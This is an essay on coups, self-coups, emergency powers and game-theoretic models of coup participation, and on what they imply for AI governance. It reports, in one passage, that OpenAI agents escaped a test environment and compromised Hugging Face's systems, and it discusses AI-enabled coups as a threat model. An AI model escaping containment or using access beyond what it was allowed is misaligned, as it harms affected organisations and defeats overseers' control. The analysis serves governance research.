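# Coups, emergency powers and societal collapse: what they imply for AI governance

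## How a legal order is overridden, and what AI policy takes for granted

A legal order is a state's constitution, laws, courts and offices, together with the habit of obeying them. It can break down in a crisis. Soldiers may depose a president, a president may close a parliament, an emergency decree may outlast its emergency, or the state may stop functioning altogether. AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, contracts and company policies people use to try to control artificial intelligence, depends on the legal order around it. A safety law needs a regulator to enforce it, and a contract that forbids some use of an AI model needs a court that will enforce it against either party and a losing party that will obey the ruling.

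Obedience belongs in the definition because text alone does not make law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* sets out a classic account of this by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973). On Kelsen's view, a rule is valid when a higher rule authorises it. The California legislature can make law because the state constitution empowers it, and the state constitution counts because the US Constitution authorises it. Nothing stands above the US Constitution, so lawyers have to presuppose what Kelsen called the basic norm, roughly "this constitution binds". A new statute can be valid before anyone has followed it, but people must by and large obey the system as a whole. Kelsen therefore accepted that when rebels overthrow a king and install a republic, lawyers come to presuppose a different basic norm, one that gives authority to the new government. The Encyclopedia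 objects that this makes legal validity rest on social facts, which Kelsen had hoped to avoid. But that dependence on obedience is the useful part of the theory for judging whether a statute will still work in a crisis.

Obedience is also a coordination problem, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. A police chief who expects every colleague to ignore a court ruling takes a large risk by enforcing it alone, but one who expects them to comply takes a risk by refusing. Obedience can therefore look solid for decades and then collapse quickly when those expectations change.

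### Five ways a legal order can fail

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. In July 2023, for example, Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and the officers who took over suspended the constitution. Coup leaders often suspend the constitution but leave ordinary statutes in force, because they still need to collect taxes and prosecute crimes.

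According to the *Conceptualizing Coups Forum*, the word "coup" in early usage described a sudden stroke by rulers against their opponents, and writers applied it to seizures both by and against a country's leaders only after the French Revolution. The older sense survives in the self-coup, a rapid, illegal seizure of extra power by a leader already in office, usually against the legislature or the courts. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. In April 1992, Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed Congress with the army's backing and suspended the parts of the constitution that stood in the way. A self-coup breaks the written law openly, though the leader may keep most of the text and later have a new constitution drafted to fit the new distribution of power.

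Emergency rule can occur without such a breach. A state of emergency is a declared legal condition in which the executive gains powers it does not normally have. The emergency constitution is the set of constitutional rules on who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, what powers it gives and when it ends. Emergency rule becomes a failure of the legal order when the powers outgrow or outlast the danger that justified them. Between June 1975 and March 1977, Indira Gandhi's government in India used the constitution's emergency article to jail opponents and censor the press. The written law stayed in place throughout and provided much of the authority for these measures.

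Gradual erosion also works through the law. Scholars use "autocratization" for any substantial decline in how democratic a state is, whether sudden or gradual, and erosion is the gradual kind. In July 2026 Zimbabwe's president signed an amendment that lengthened the current presidential and parliamentary terms from five to seven years and moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030. In an opinion article, *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, Pousadela (2026) points out that a military takeover can get a country suspended from the African Union, while presidents who rewrite the rules have so far faced no penalty. The dataset in *Incumbent takeovers* lists 495 episodes by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. It includes some self-coups because the line between the two is blurred. Goldsmith describes incumbent takeovers as incremental and "quasi-legal", and treats self-coups as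 overlapping with them.

Finally, a state can lose the ability to apply its laws. Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's capacity to govern, feed and protect its people. After President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, Somalia had no working national government for years. No national court or police force remained to apply the statutes, so they lost their effect without having to be repealed. Governments prepare for milder versions of this with continuity-of-government plans, meant to keep lawful authority working after a disaster or an attack.

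An AI statute could therefore stay on the books unchanged through all five kinds of failure, so its text is weak evidence that it would still restrain anyone.

### Regulators keep their staff and governments obey courts

Much AI policy concerns frontier AI developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models. Nearly all of it assumes working institutions, mostly without saying so. This is not unusual, since traffic law does the same. But AI policy depends more on some of these assumptions than on others, and documents vary in how openly they state them.

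The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly relies on regulators. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires every member state to provide its AI authorities with adequate money, equipment and people. Enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI must be "permanently available". States review these requirements every year and report to the European Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate. If a state's authority exists only on paper, the article provides no fallback beyond these reports and any recommendations that follow from them.

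Staffing has lagged even when member states faced nothing worse than ordinary administrative delay. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list included only eight of 27 contact points in March 2026. A country missing from the list may still have a regulator, and the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier systems. Enforcement also depends on courts. National authorities can demand documents and impose fines, but a company that refuses to pay loses nothing unless a judge orders payment and officials carry out the order.

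In *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock ask governments to build this kind of capacity before they need it. They respond to the worry that stronger regulators might abuse their powers by saying that elected branches should oversee them (Congress and the White House in the United States, parliament in the EU). That answer works as long as the elected branches stay within the law. Winter and Bullock do plan for other kinds of crisis, and suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency.

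Recent incidents have made this need real. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where both essayists work, held a public discussion in August 2026 after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). In one case, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and a defined government response to be in place before the next major incident.

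### Emergency powers end with the emergency

The AI Act has a small emergency clause. Normally a high-risk AI system, such as some used by police, must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into service. The clause as adopted in 2024, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, lets a regulator authorise a system "for a limited period" while the assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases the police may start using a system first and ask for permission during or after use. If the regulator refuses, the police must stop at once and discard the results.

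The drafters considered crises with some care, but they left out a sunset clause, which would end the permission on a fixed date unless someone renewed it. The permission instead lasts until the assessment is finished. The article says this must happen without undue delay, but a regulator under pressure could let it drag on. A refusal has effect only if a police force obeys a market regulator in the middle of an emergency.

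Outside AI, some scholars openly state the assumption as a condition. Defending one emergency-powers framework on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, they write that it would operate only in established democracies where courts actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them. This condition excludes the countries where emergency powers are most likely to go wrong.

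Winter and Bullock do not make this assumption. They say they deliberately left wider emergency authority out of their proposals because a government might use it to entrench itself. A lecture published by LawAI goes further and puts the growth of emergency powers first among five mechanisms by which AI will concentrate authority in the White House.

### AI rules bind the government as well as companies

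The AI Act binds some state bodies but expressly exempts some state uses of AI. Article 70 has the European Data Protection Supervisor oversee the EU's own institutions, and Article 46 requires police forces to ask for permission. Yet the Act's statement of scope, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that anyone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore doesn't apply to an army that runs a model only for military purposes. The reach of the exclusion is disputed. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that other laws may narrow it and that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw in practice.

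Other proposals address the gap directly. Winter and Bullock propose that governments use only law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse unlawful actions even when the people they work for order them. Officials would first need tests of how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, and a statute would then forbid them to use systems that fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, recommends a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Both rules would restrict the state's own executive, so they depend on a legislature that can pass them over the executive's objections and a court that can enforce them. A self-coup usually attacks both of these bodies.

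### Property, contracts and company charters keep their force

Forethought also wants AI developers to write safeguards into their terms of service for government customers. It concedes that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" on the way to seizing power, but replies that nobody can unilaterally remove terms that the technology itself enforces, and that a leader who never sees an opportunity may never try. This reply has some force against an opportunist, but less against a head of state who can compel the company to change the technology.

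A dispute between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, shows what can happen to contract terms when a state objects to them. Anthropic stated that its contracts with the department had never included the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two exceptions named in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Talks over these exceptions reached an impasse, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

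The courts then split. In August a California judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing functions the department regarded as authorised by contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

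The two sides took their dispute to court, so the legal order did not break down. But the company could keep its terms only by losing the customer. Winter and Bullock, writing before either ruling, thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They added that in a real emergency, one might want an executive to be able to cut an AI company out of defence supply chains or force it to modify a model. It is hard to write a law that allows these actions in a real emergency but prevents their abuse.

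Charters and property rights also depend on enforcement. A charter that gives a trust or foundation the right to appoint a developer's directors matters only if a court would remove directors installed by anyone else. Owning a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives little protection against someone who can seize the machines that hold them.

### The people who operate weapons, networks and offices can refuse unlawful orders

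Few policies spell out this last assumption. The clearest statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It observes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. The result would be an AI-enabled coup, in which AI systems do work that once needed many willing people.

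Anthropic's remedy is to have Claude regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power require, and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. For the most flagrant attempts, the refusal is absolute, whatever the instructions. In less clear cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy itself, based on whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether the actors are working openly. The absolute rule forbids Claude from helping but does not direct it to stop others.

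The document also addresses the failure that law-following AI handles worst, which is the concentration of power by legal means. An agent that obeys the law will go along with a lawful emergency decree, or with a constitutional amendment that postpones an election. Anthropic writes that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This helps where the law fails, but it invites dispute over who gave a company's model the authority to judge. The Washington ruling shows that the Pentagon, for its part, considered a supplier that might build refusals into its product a security risk.

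### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Coups have been rare in stable democracies, as Forethought notes, and nobody has yet carried out a takeover with advanced AI. The available data therefore come mostly from states unlike the ones where frontier developers work, and from takeovers that relied on people to carry them out. Statistics can identify the conditions that accompanied those takeovers, but not what happens once software replaces the soldiers. Researchers can use a formal model to study what changes when a plot needs ten people instead of ten thousand, though the answer depends on the model's assumptions about why people join. Case histories record what particular officers and judges did under pressure, which no dataset captures well, but they are prone to hindsight bias. Experimenters can give unlawful orders to AI models directly, in settings where nothing is at stake. Legal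 texts set out what a government is allowed to do. Scenario studies can cover situations with no precedent, but there are no outcomes to check them against. These methods go wrong in different ways, so a finding supported by several of them deserves more trust than a finding supported by only one.

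## Constitutional theory of emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency*, an economic analysis by researchers at Hamburg and Aarhus. The usual justification goes back at least to the English philosopher John Locke, who argued that legislators cannot foresee every danger, so the executive must sometimes act for the public good without legal permission, or even against the law. Locke called this power prerogative, and McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, traces much of the modern debate to it. Constitution-makers who agree that legislators cannot foresee every danger, but fear an executive acting outside the law, define emergency powers in advance and limit them.

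Limits on emergency powers do not always work. A hurricane hit the Dominican Republic in 1930, soon after Rafael Trujillo became president. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and he ruled for decades. Most of the theory is a dispute about whether limits written in advance can bind someone who already holds emergency powers.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, elected each year. In a crisis the Senate could call for a dictator, and one of the consuls then named him. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) stresses that the consul could not name himself. The consuls stood to lose power, so they had good reason to resist an unnecessary appointment. A dictator commanded armies and could put people to death, but he depended on the Senate for money.

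A Roman dictator also received a specific task, such as fighting a war, holding an election or hammering a ritual nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. Lucius Manlius was appointed to hammer the nail in 363 BC but began raising troops for a war instead. The tribunes, who represented the common people, opposed him until he resigned, and he faced prosecution the following year.

Many accounts add that a dictator could serve no more than six months. Ackerman calls this a rigid limit that none of about ninety dictators broke. The historian Wilson, who examined the office case by case in *Dictator* (2021), disagrees. A 2022 review of the book explains that some dictators served longer and that the working rule was to resign once the task was done. Among 66 cases, Wilson found one dictator who tried to outstay his mandate.

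According to Wilson, the limit on a Roman dictator's power was set by an event rather than a date. Permission under the emergency clause in the EU's AI Act likewise lasts until the conformity assessment is finished. The Roman limit worked partly because of conditions that legal drafters cannot reproduce. Early dictators probably could not count on an army loyal to them personally, and they returned to live among the nobles who had watched them govern.

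After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Then Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the office. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, Sulla advised the Romans to set no fixed term and to let the dictator serve until the city, Italy and the government stood on a firm foundation. An assembly passed the necessary law. Sulla rewrote much of the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days, long enough to hold elections. In 46 BC he took the office for ten years, and in early 44 BC he took it with no end date. He died within weeks, and his ally Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished.

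Both men could cite a legal grant of power. But they had dropped the narrow task and the expectation of leaving soon, and nobody else in Rome commanded enough soldiers to restore these limits.

### Restoring the constitution or replacing it

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator holds a commission from an existing authority and suspends parts of the constitution in order to save it. A sovereign dictator claims to act for the people in making a new constitution, so the old one cannot limit him. The two can be hard to tell apart at first because both begin by suspending rights and ruling by decree. A dictator's stated aim may not settle the question, since even Sulla said he was restoring the Roman Republic.

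A year later Schmitt went further and wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that no law can list every extreme emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. In his view, whoever makes that decision holds supreme power, whatever the constitution provides.

But it does not follow that one person must decide. A constitution can let a president declare an emergency, require parliament to vote on renewing it, and let a court rule on whether both followed the procedure. A Schmittian would answer that if the three disagree in a real crisis, one of them will prevail, and the constitution's text cannot settle which. This is probably right about a state close to breaking down. Ackerman replies that most emergencies do not bring a state to that point. Terrorists can kill many people, but they cannot install a rival government in a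 stable democracy.

Schmitt's picture also has a factual problem, because there may be no single moment of decision for anyone to control. A 2023 post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization, which draws on case studies by the International Commission of Jurists, argues that emergencies seldom start or stop suddenly. Governments usually bring in emergency powers over weeks, months or years, and keep them long after the threat has gone.

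In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied Rome, Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and proposed eleven conditions to constrain commissarial dictatorship. He argued that emergency rule must be indispensable to preserving the state and its constitution. Those who will hold the powers must not decide when the powers begin or end, and the government must arrange from the start for them to end. No measure should be permanent. Afterwards, the holders must answer for everything they did, and the country should return as closely as possible to its earlier condition.

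Nobody enforces Rossiter's conditions for using emergency powers, and a leader who can ignore a constitution can ignore them too. However, one condition, that someone other than the leader must agree before the powers continue, partly enforces itself because that person or body can refuse.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, turned this condition into a timetable. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority votes to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months requires 60 per cent of the vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator".

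Suppose a governing party holds 248 of 400 seats, or 62 per cent, and everyone votes with their party. Parliament is sitting when terrorists attack.

| Vote | When it falls | Share needed | Votes needed | Government's 248 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One week after the declaration | More than half | 201 | Enough |
| Second | Two to three months later | 60% | 240 | Enough |
| Third | Two months later | 70% | 280 | 32 short |
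| Fourth onwards | Every two months | 80% | 320 | 72 short |

The emergency ends at the third vote, four to five and a half months after it began. To extend it, the government would need the votes of 32 of the 152 opposition members. Ackerman expects this to restrain the government from the first week, because opposition members could refuse their votes if it had abused its powers.

South Africa's constitution, which Ackerman praises as the first to contain such an escalator, stops at 60 per cent. A party with that share of seats could therefore renew an emergency every three months for as long as it kept them. This was a realistic worry, since the African National Congress had won 266 of 400 seats in 1999. Israel has no rising threshold. Its parliament can renew an emergency each year by simple majority, and the country has been in one since its founding in 1948. Ackerman thinks Poland is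 too strict, because it allows 90 days and then a single extension of 60. If the danger is still there on day 151, the government has to choose between breaking the law and leaving people exposed, and he thinks it will break the law.

The escalator needs supporting rules. A government short of votes will be tempted to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman gives opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. He bars censorship. He would also let a government declare an emergency only after an actual attack, because security services can always produce a secret report of a looming danger. Once an emergency has lapsed, the threshold for declaring a new one falls in the same two-month steps. The party with 62 per cent could therefore declare another emergency after two months, but only if there had been another attack.

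That last rule suits terrorism much better than AI. The first sign of a dangerous AI model may well be an internal test result or a classified report, which Ackerman refuses to accept as evidence. Waiting for visible harm could mean waiting too long. But dropping the rule would let a government declare an emergency on evidence that nobody outside it can check.

Ackerman also considers the objection that officials who have formal emergency powers will use them for moderate crises. He replies that without such powers, judges have to manage the panic, and they tend to defer to the government until the danger has passed. The US Supreme Court deferred in 1944, when it upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes.

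### If the government ignores the vote

If the government lost the third vote and announced that the emergency would continue anyway, Ackerman would rely on the courts. His emergency constitution would order judges to start hearing detainees' petitions for release as soon as the emergency legally ended. Every prison governor holding a detainee would then have to choose between the president and the constitution. Some would hand their prisoners over, and the president would have to take further illegal steps in public.

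He writes that this might provoke a popular movement in defence of the constitution, "or it may not". The escalator adds clarity, because people can argue for years over whether a danger still justifies detention, but anyone can see that 248 is less than 280. If obedience is a coordination problem, as the previous section argued, a number that everyone can check helps officials predict what their colleagues will do. This does not help if those colleagues have already decided to side with the president.

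A careful government would change the rule rather than ignore the vote. Ackerman concedes that his plan has no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution and suggests passing much of it as an ordinary statute. Congress could repeal that statute by simple majority with the president's agreement, so if the president's party controlled both chambers, the escalator would bind the president only until the party decided to remove it.

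### Acting outside the law or staying within it

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that making emergency powers legal at all risks letting them spread into ordinary law, and cites Israel as one example. He proposes that officials who believe they must break the law do so openly and then submit to the public's judgement. Voters can re-elect them, prosecutors can decline to charge them, and a legislature can pass an act of indemnity. If the public refuses to excuse them, they face the consequences. Gross sees the officials' uncertainty about the outcome as the safeguard, because it makes acting illegally riskier.

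Ackerman thinks emergency action outside the law could escalate, because officials who have treated breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more panic to keep ruling. Gross can reply that these officials take a personal risk, but that risk deters only people who expect to leave office and face an independent prosecutor. Public ratification may even reward a self-coup. Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress was popular, and voters approved his new constitution in 1993.

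McCardle also objects on behalf of people the state has abused. They might win damages in court and then see the legislature indemnify their abusers, so the court's judgement would no longer be final on whether the state had wronged them.

The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus rejects the idea of a zone without law, which he calls a "black hole". McCardle explains that Dyzenhaus relies on Kelsen's view that law constitutes the state, so an official who steps outside the law has no public authority. Dyzenhaus wants legislators, judges and officials to invent new forms of review that are fast enough for a crisis. He is just as worried by "grey holes", where some review exists but is too weak to restrain anyone, because they make lawless action look lawful.

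New Zealand's first COVID-19 lockdown shows both the appeal of this position and its limits. In *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020), the High Court found that the government's order to stay at home was justified but had no legal basis for the first nine days. The government did not defy the court, and the ruling set no precedent for unlawful orders. But the court ruled in August, months after those nine days in March and April. Review this late can preserve the law for the next emergency and still not help anyone during the current one.

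McCardle proposes a compromise in which the executive may breach a statute if a court finds the action consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. This gives victims a final ruling, which Gross's model does not. It also requires judges to decide which illegal acts the constitution implicitly permits, under pressure and with few rules to guide them.

### Whether law or politics restrains the executive

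The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that Dyzenhaus is asking for the impossible. In *The Executive Unbound* they argue that US administrative law is full of black and grey holes and always will be. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, gives two of their examples. An agency can skip public consultation on a new rule if it asserts "good cause", and courts may strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary or capricious", a phrase that can mean almost anything. The reviewer replies that vague standards help judges, who can tighten their scrutiny whenever they like. Judges can do this, but if they wait until the danger has passed, they restrain only the next government.

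Posner and Vermeule argue more broadly that law barely constrains the modern president. Gene Healy, in a hostile review, quotes them as calling the legally constrained executive "a historical curiosity". But Posner and Vermeule think that the need for votes, public support and a reputation for honesty restrains presidents well enough.

The 2008 financial crisis is a good test of whether law constrains the executive. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) opens with a White House meeting that September, when the Treasury wanted 700 billion dollars to rescue the banks. Four days after the meeting, the House of Representatives voted the plan down, and markets fell sharply. Congress passed a revised version that Friday. The House refused for political reasons, but the administration had to ask only because the constitution gives Congress control of public money. In December,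 after a rescue for carmakers had failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush lent the carmakers some of the money that Congress had provided for financial institutions. The law forced the administration to ask Congress for the money but did not stop it from spending some of it on something else.

A review on the legal site Lawfare asks whether political restraint would work as well if people stopped believing that law should bind the executive, since voters and legislators often object to an act because it is illegal. Posner and Vermeule reply that a president who wants to be trusted will accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing people from the other party. Their argument may apply less to a president who controls the army and the electoral commission, because such a president needs less trust.

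Mortenson, in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, disputes Posner and Vermeule's factual claim. He notes that many constitutional rules depend on what most people would call voluntary compliance, and that officials often comply even when it means giving up a policy they want. The two sides may be closer than they seem. If a president obeys a statute because breaking it would turn Congress and the public against him, Posner and Vermeule can count this as politics, but the statute is still part of the reason he holds back.

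### Emergency powers beyond national security

Bush's loans to the carmakers are also the only American example of success in *Emergency Powers for Good* (Chachko and Linos, 2024). Most of the theory assumes that governments use emergency powers to return to normal, through measures proportionate to the threat. Chachko and Linos observe that governments now also use them to make lasting reforms, and argue that courts should sometimes allow this. They would drop the proportionality test for such reforms, since a lasting reform is by definition out of proportion to a temporary crisis. They would instead require broad political consensus and a stricter ban on discrimination, one that covers indirect harm to vulnerable groups such as isolated communities. They would keep the older requirements of a severe crisis, open procedure and a time limit.

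Joe Biden's plan to forgive student debt fails the test because nobody in the opposing party supported it. Donald Trump's border wall fails because Congress voted against it twice. The carmakers' rescue passes because George W. Bush, President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of both chambers all backed it. The European Union's pandemic recovery fund, Next Generation EU, which nearly doubled the EU budget, also passes. Chachko and Linos found that the EU treaty's emergency article was used more than a dozen times between 2021 and 2024. The article bypasses the European Parliament and lets member states act by supermajority instead of unanimity.

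Schmidt and Kimbrell, analysts at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, attack the proposal in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They argue that a crisis can produce a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people support measures they would otherwise resist and opponents keep quiet. They also think the test can be adjusted to suit the result. Congress refused to fund the wall, but it had also refused to rescue the carmakers, and many Republicans opposed that rescue. And a reform meant to last cannot really have a time limit.

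Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that the discrimination test guards against a consensus built on fear, and that time limits stop such a consensus from becoming entrenched. The discrimination test helps when a frightened majority turns on a minority, but it does little when that majority gives the government too much power over everyone. Time limits are a weaker safeguard still, because a power can expire while its results remain. In September 2024, a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, proposed making key parts of the EU's pandemic fund permanent.

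Their proposal matters for AI because an AI crisis could easily be economic. A government facing mass unemployment or a failing payments system might use emergency powers to take over data centres or merge AI developers, which would be hard to undo. Ackerman's rule would give opponents a fixed date and a number of votes to hold out for. Chachko and Linos would have a judge decide whether there had been enough agreement, and they accept that the amount needed may vary by case.

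## Models of why soldiers and officials join or refuse a coup

Army officers in a coup face much the same choice as the prison governors in Ackerman's plan, but with less time and more at stake. A colonel who learns that a coup has begun has a few hours to decide whether to join it. He knows little about what other commanders are doing, and he may be imprisoned or killed if he picks the losing side.

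Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in his book *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers' and officials' choices to join or refuse a coup largely decide whether it succeeds. He treats a coup as a coordination problem among armed units, each of which wants to be on the winning side.

### Officers who back the likely winner

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They chose the likely winner, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Singh therefore rejects the older view that a coup is like an election inside the armed forces, which the more popular side wins. He also rejects the view that it is like a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Rebels and loyalists both hope to govern the country afterwards, so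 they avoid wrecking it, and the losers usually surrender or flee instead of fighting to the end. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) sets out both objections.

According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models the choice to join or refuse a coup as a battle of the sexes, a game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than split. For officers, a split can mean civil war. In a 2022 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh says the Spanish Civil War, which began with an unresolved coup, still haunts military officers. Some officers say they backed a side they disliked because it was starting to win and they feared bloodshed.

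Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, studied the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and interviewed participants in ten Ghanaian attempts. He wrote on the political science site Good Authority that he spent 300 hours talking with the participants, around six hours per interview, and then questioned other people who knew them. He still found motives hard to establish. Some plotters persuaded him that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he later learned that they had begun plotting years earlier.

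The same caution applies to Singh's main finding, because an officer who changed sides to save his career has good reason to say that he did it to prevent bloodshed. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so they may reflect the habits of one army.

### The decision rule

A short calculation captures the officer's choice. Suppose he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. If he joins, he gains *R* when it succeeds and loses *P* when it fails. If he stays loyal, he loses *Q* when it succeeds, perhaps because the new rulers dismiss him, and nothing when it fails. His expected results are:

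- Joining: *pR* − (1 − *p*)*P*
- Staying loyal: −*pQ*

He does better by joining when the first exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*P* + *R* + *Q*) > *P*, so he should join when *p* is greater than *P*/(*P* + *R* + *Q*).

If *P* is 6 and *R* and *Q* are both 2, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. If the plotters threaten to jail loyal officers instead of dismissing them, *Q* might rise to 4, and the threshold would fall to 6/12, or 0.5. The officer would then join at a lower chance of success, even though the plotters have not offered him a larger reward.

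The rule also explains how an officer could join a coup he opposes. Suppose he would hate serving the new rulers, so that *R* is −1, but would suffer more if they punished him. With *P* at 6 and *Q* at 2, the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86. His opposition raises the threshold, but he still joins if he thinks the coup's chance of success is higher than that. An officer refuses whatever the odds only if he would find serving the new rulers at least as bad as being punished by them.

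### Why the same army can go either way

The difficulty is that *p* depends on what the other officers do. Imagine a hundred equal units, with a chance of success equal to the share that join. No single unit changes the odds much. With the original numbers, an officer's results at the two extremes are:

| What the other units do | He joins | He stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| All join | Gains 2 | Loses 2 |
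| None join | Loses 6 | Loses nothing |

In both rows, the officer does best by copying the others. "All join" and "none join" are therefore both stable, because no officer gains by being the only one to stay loyal or the only one to rebel. The officers' opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

The tipping point is 60 units. If officers expect 50 units to join, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. But if a dawn broadcast convinces them all that 70 units have already joined, they join too, and the coup succeeds even if the plotters were lying.

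A public broadcast coordinates officers better than a hundred private phone calls. An officer who hears an announcement on national radio knows that other commanders probably heard it too, and that they know he did, whereas after a private call he does not know whether they got one. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and according to a review on Good Authority, Singh took the idea from the political scientist Michael Chwe. Even an officer who knows that the broadcast is false may join if he thinks his colleagues believe it.

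Singh therefore thinks it matters what plotters broadcast, as well as whether they seize the station. He thinks they should announce that they have already won and that any resistance is minor, rather than argue that their cause is just, and he calls this "making a fact". The Strategy Bridge cites his example of Hugo Chávez, whose coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed after the plotters broadcast a garbled message.

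The Soviet case is harder for theories based on strength to explain, because the plotters included the heads of the security forces and had far more power than their opponents. Orbach recounts that Boris Yeltsin's camp spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and cancelled an assault on the parliament building at the last moment.

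### Predicting which outcome will happen

If both outcomes are stable, the simple model cannot predict which one will occur. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people see the government's strength slightly differently, an approach called global games. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies it to coup data from 1950 to 2021. In the paper's model, a government's strength is the share of potential participants needed to topple it. Each person gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of that share and attacks only if the estimate is low enough. Under the model's assumptions, only one cutoff is worth following if everyone else follows it too, so the model gives a single prediction.

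Baker and colleagues assume that people who stay out lose nothing if the coup succeeds, which sets *Q* to zero in the decision rule. If *Q* is restored and the errors in the estimates shrink almost to nothing, the government falls when its strength is at or below (*R* + *Q*)/(*P* + *R* + *Q*). With the original numbers, the officers topple any government that 40 or fewer of the hundred units could bring down. Raising *Q* to 4 increases that threshold to 50. A government that takes 45 units to topple would therefore survive if the plotters did not punish those who stayed out, but fall if they imposed a penalty of 4.

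These exact cutoffs deserve some caution. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory tests that gave the theory only limited support, and other tests in which simpler models of reasoning often predicted people's choices better.

Past coup attempts also affect what officers expect of each other. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), a government that has survived one attempt becomes safer because every officer now knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then hold back, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to hold back too. Conversely, Singh argues that where a coup has succeeded, officers who remember it expect their colleagues to back the next one. According to The Strategy Bridge, past failures probably matter little when a new and respected officer leads the attempt.

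### Why generals succeed more often than colonels

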